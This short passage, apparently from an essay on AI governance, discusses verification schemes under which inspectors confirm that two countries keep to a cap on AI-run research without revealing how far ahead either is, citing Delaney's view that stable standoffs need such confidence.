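The example suggests limiting what such inspections reveal. If two countries agreed not to let AI run its own research beyond a certain point, inspectors could report whether each was keeping to the limit without revealing exactly how far apart they were. That would reassure a government that feared a secret breakthrough, without showing a government that was only slightly behind how close it was to winning. Delaney thinks any lasting standoff depends on this kind of confidence, because a side that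 suspects cheating has a reason to break the agreement first.
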